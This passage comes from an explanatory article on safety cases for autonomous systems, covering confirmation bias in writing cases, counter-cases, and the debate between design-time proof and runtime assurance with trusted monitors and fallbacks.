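Critics reply that the people who write a case often want to release the system, so they look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

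*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments often undermine the evaluation of cases, and that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Manipulation is a particular risk when a small change in a subjective figure has a large effect. In the conservative Bayesian method, for example, an assessor who raises their initial confidence from 90% to 95% no longer needs 69 million miles of road tests.

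One remedy is to write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not acceptable. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A counter-case is likely to work better if the person writing it doesn't depend on the release going ahead.

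Accident statistics can't easily settle the dispute, because industries that require safety cases often also have stricter inspections and other rules. A case is probably most useful if the makers write it while they can still change the design or cancel the release. Once they have decided to release the system, they have little reason to look hard for defeaters.

### Proof at design time or assurance at run time

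Engineers also disagree about how much they should prove before release. Developers in aviation and rail have traditionally aimed for safety by design. Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that this approach can't cope with the complexity of autonomous systems.

Traditional risk analysis requires engineers to list the hazards in advance, and one catalogue for autonomous vehicles already includes 176 types. Formal verification also has basic limits when vehicles interact in changing numbers and places. Even if every vehicle behaves correctly, the traffic as a whole may still fail. For example, if four vehicles arrive at a four-way stop together and each gives way to another, as the rules require, none of them ever moves.

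Sifakis and Harel favour runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted fallback. They consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate the system as a whole. They don't accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety, because some miles test the system much more than others. Engineers would have to show how thoroughly the simulation covers the relevant situations.

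One argument for proof at design time is that a proof covers every state its assumptions allow, whereas simulation covers only a sample of situations. Even with runtime assurance, engineers have to show before release that the monitor signals early enough and that the fallback is safe. However, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* points out that fine-tuning a network for a particular task changes its weights and invalidates earlier proofs.

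The two positions overlap considerably. Sifakis and Harel accept that engineers must build the trusted parts from system models and validate them. They also recommend "relative verification", in which engineers prove that the conventional parts are correct, assuming that the learned parts are. An example is the proof that the delivery vehicle stops in time once the detector reports a person. Ellis and colleagues describe a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that combines formal proofs at design time with runtime monitoring.

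The remaining disagreement is about whether to release a vehicle when nobody can prove that its behaviour as a whole is safe. Experiments are unlikely to settle this for the strictest requirements. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that researchers can compare redundant software with formal verification experimentally only on systems that fail often enough to produce data.

Runtime assurance can also include calculating how far to trust the system at a given moment. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, do this for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a simulated runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line. A separate probabilistic model combines these estimates with earlier positions to calculate the probability that the true distance is less than 2 metres. If a camera image looks unfamiliar, this model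 no longer treats it as good evidence of the aircraft's position. A low probability can prompt someone to intervene.

Asaadi and colleagues built the probabilistic model from different data samples than those used for the network, but both sets came from the same simulated environments. A runway unlike any in the simulator could therefore cause errors in both the model and the network. The researchers would also have people revise the written case between missions, rather than have the system change it during one. The delivery vehicle's makers would have to revise its case after every retraining and every change to its operational design domain.
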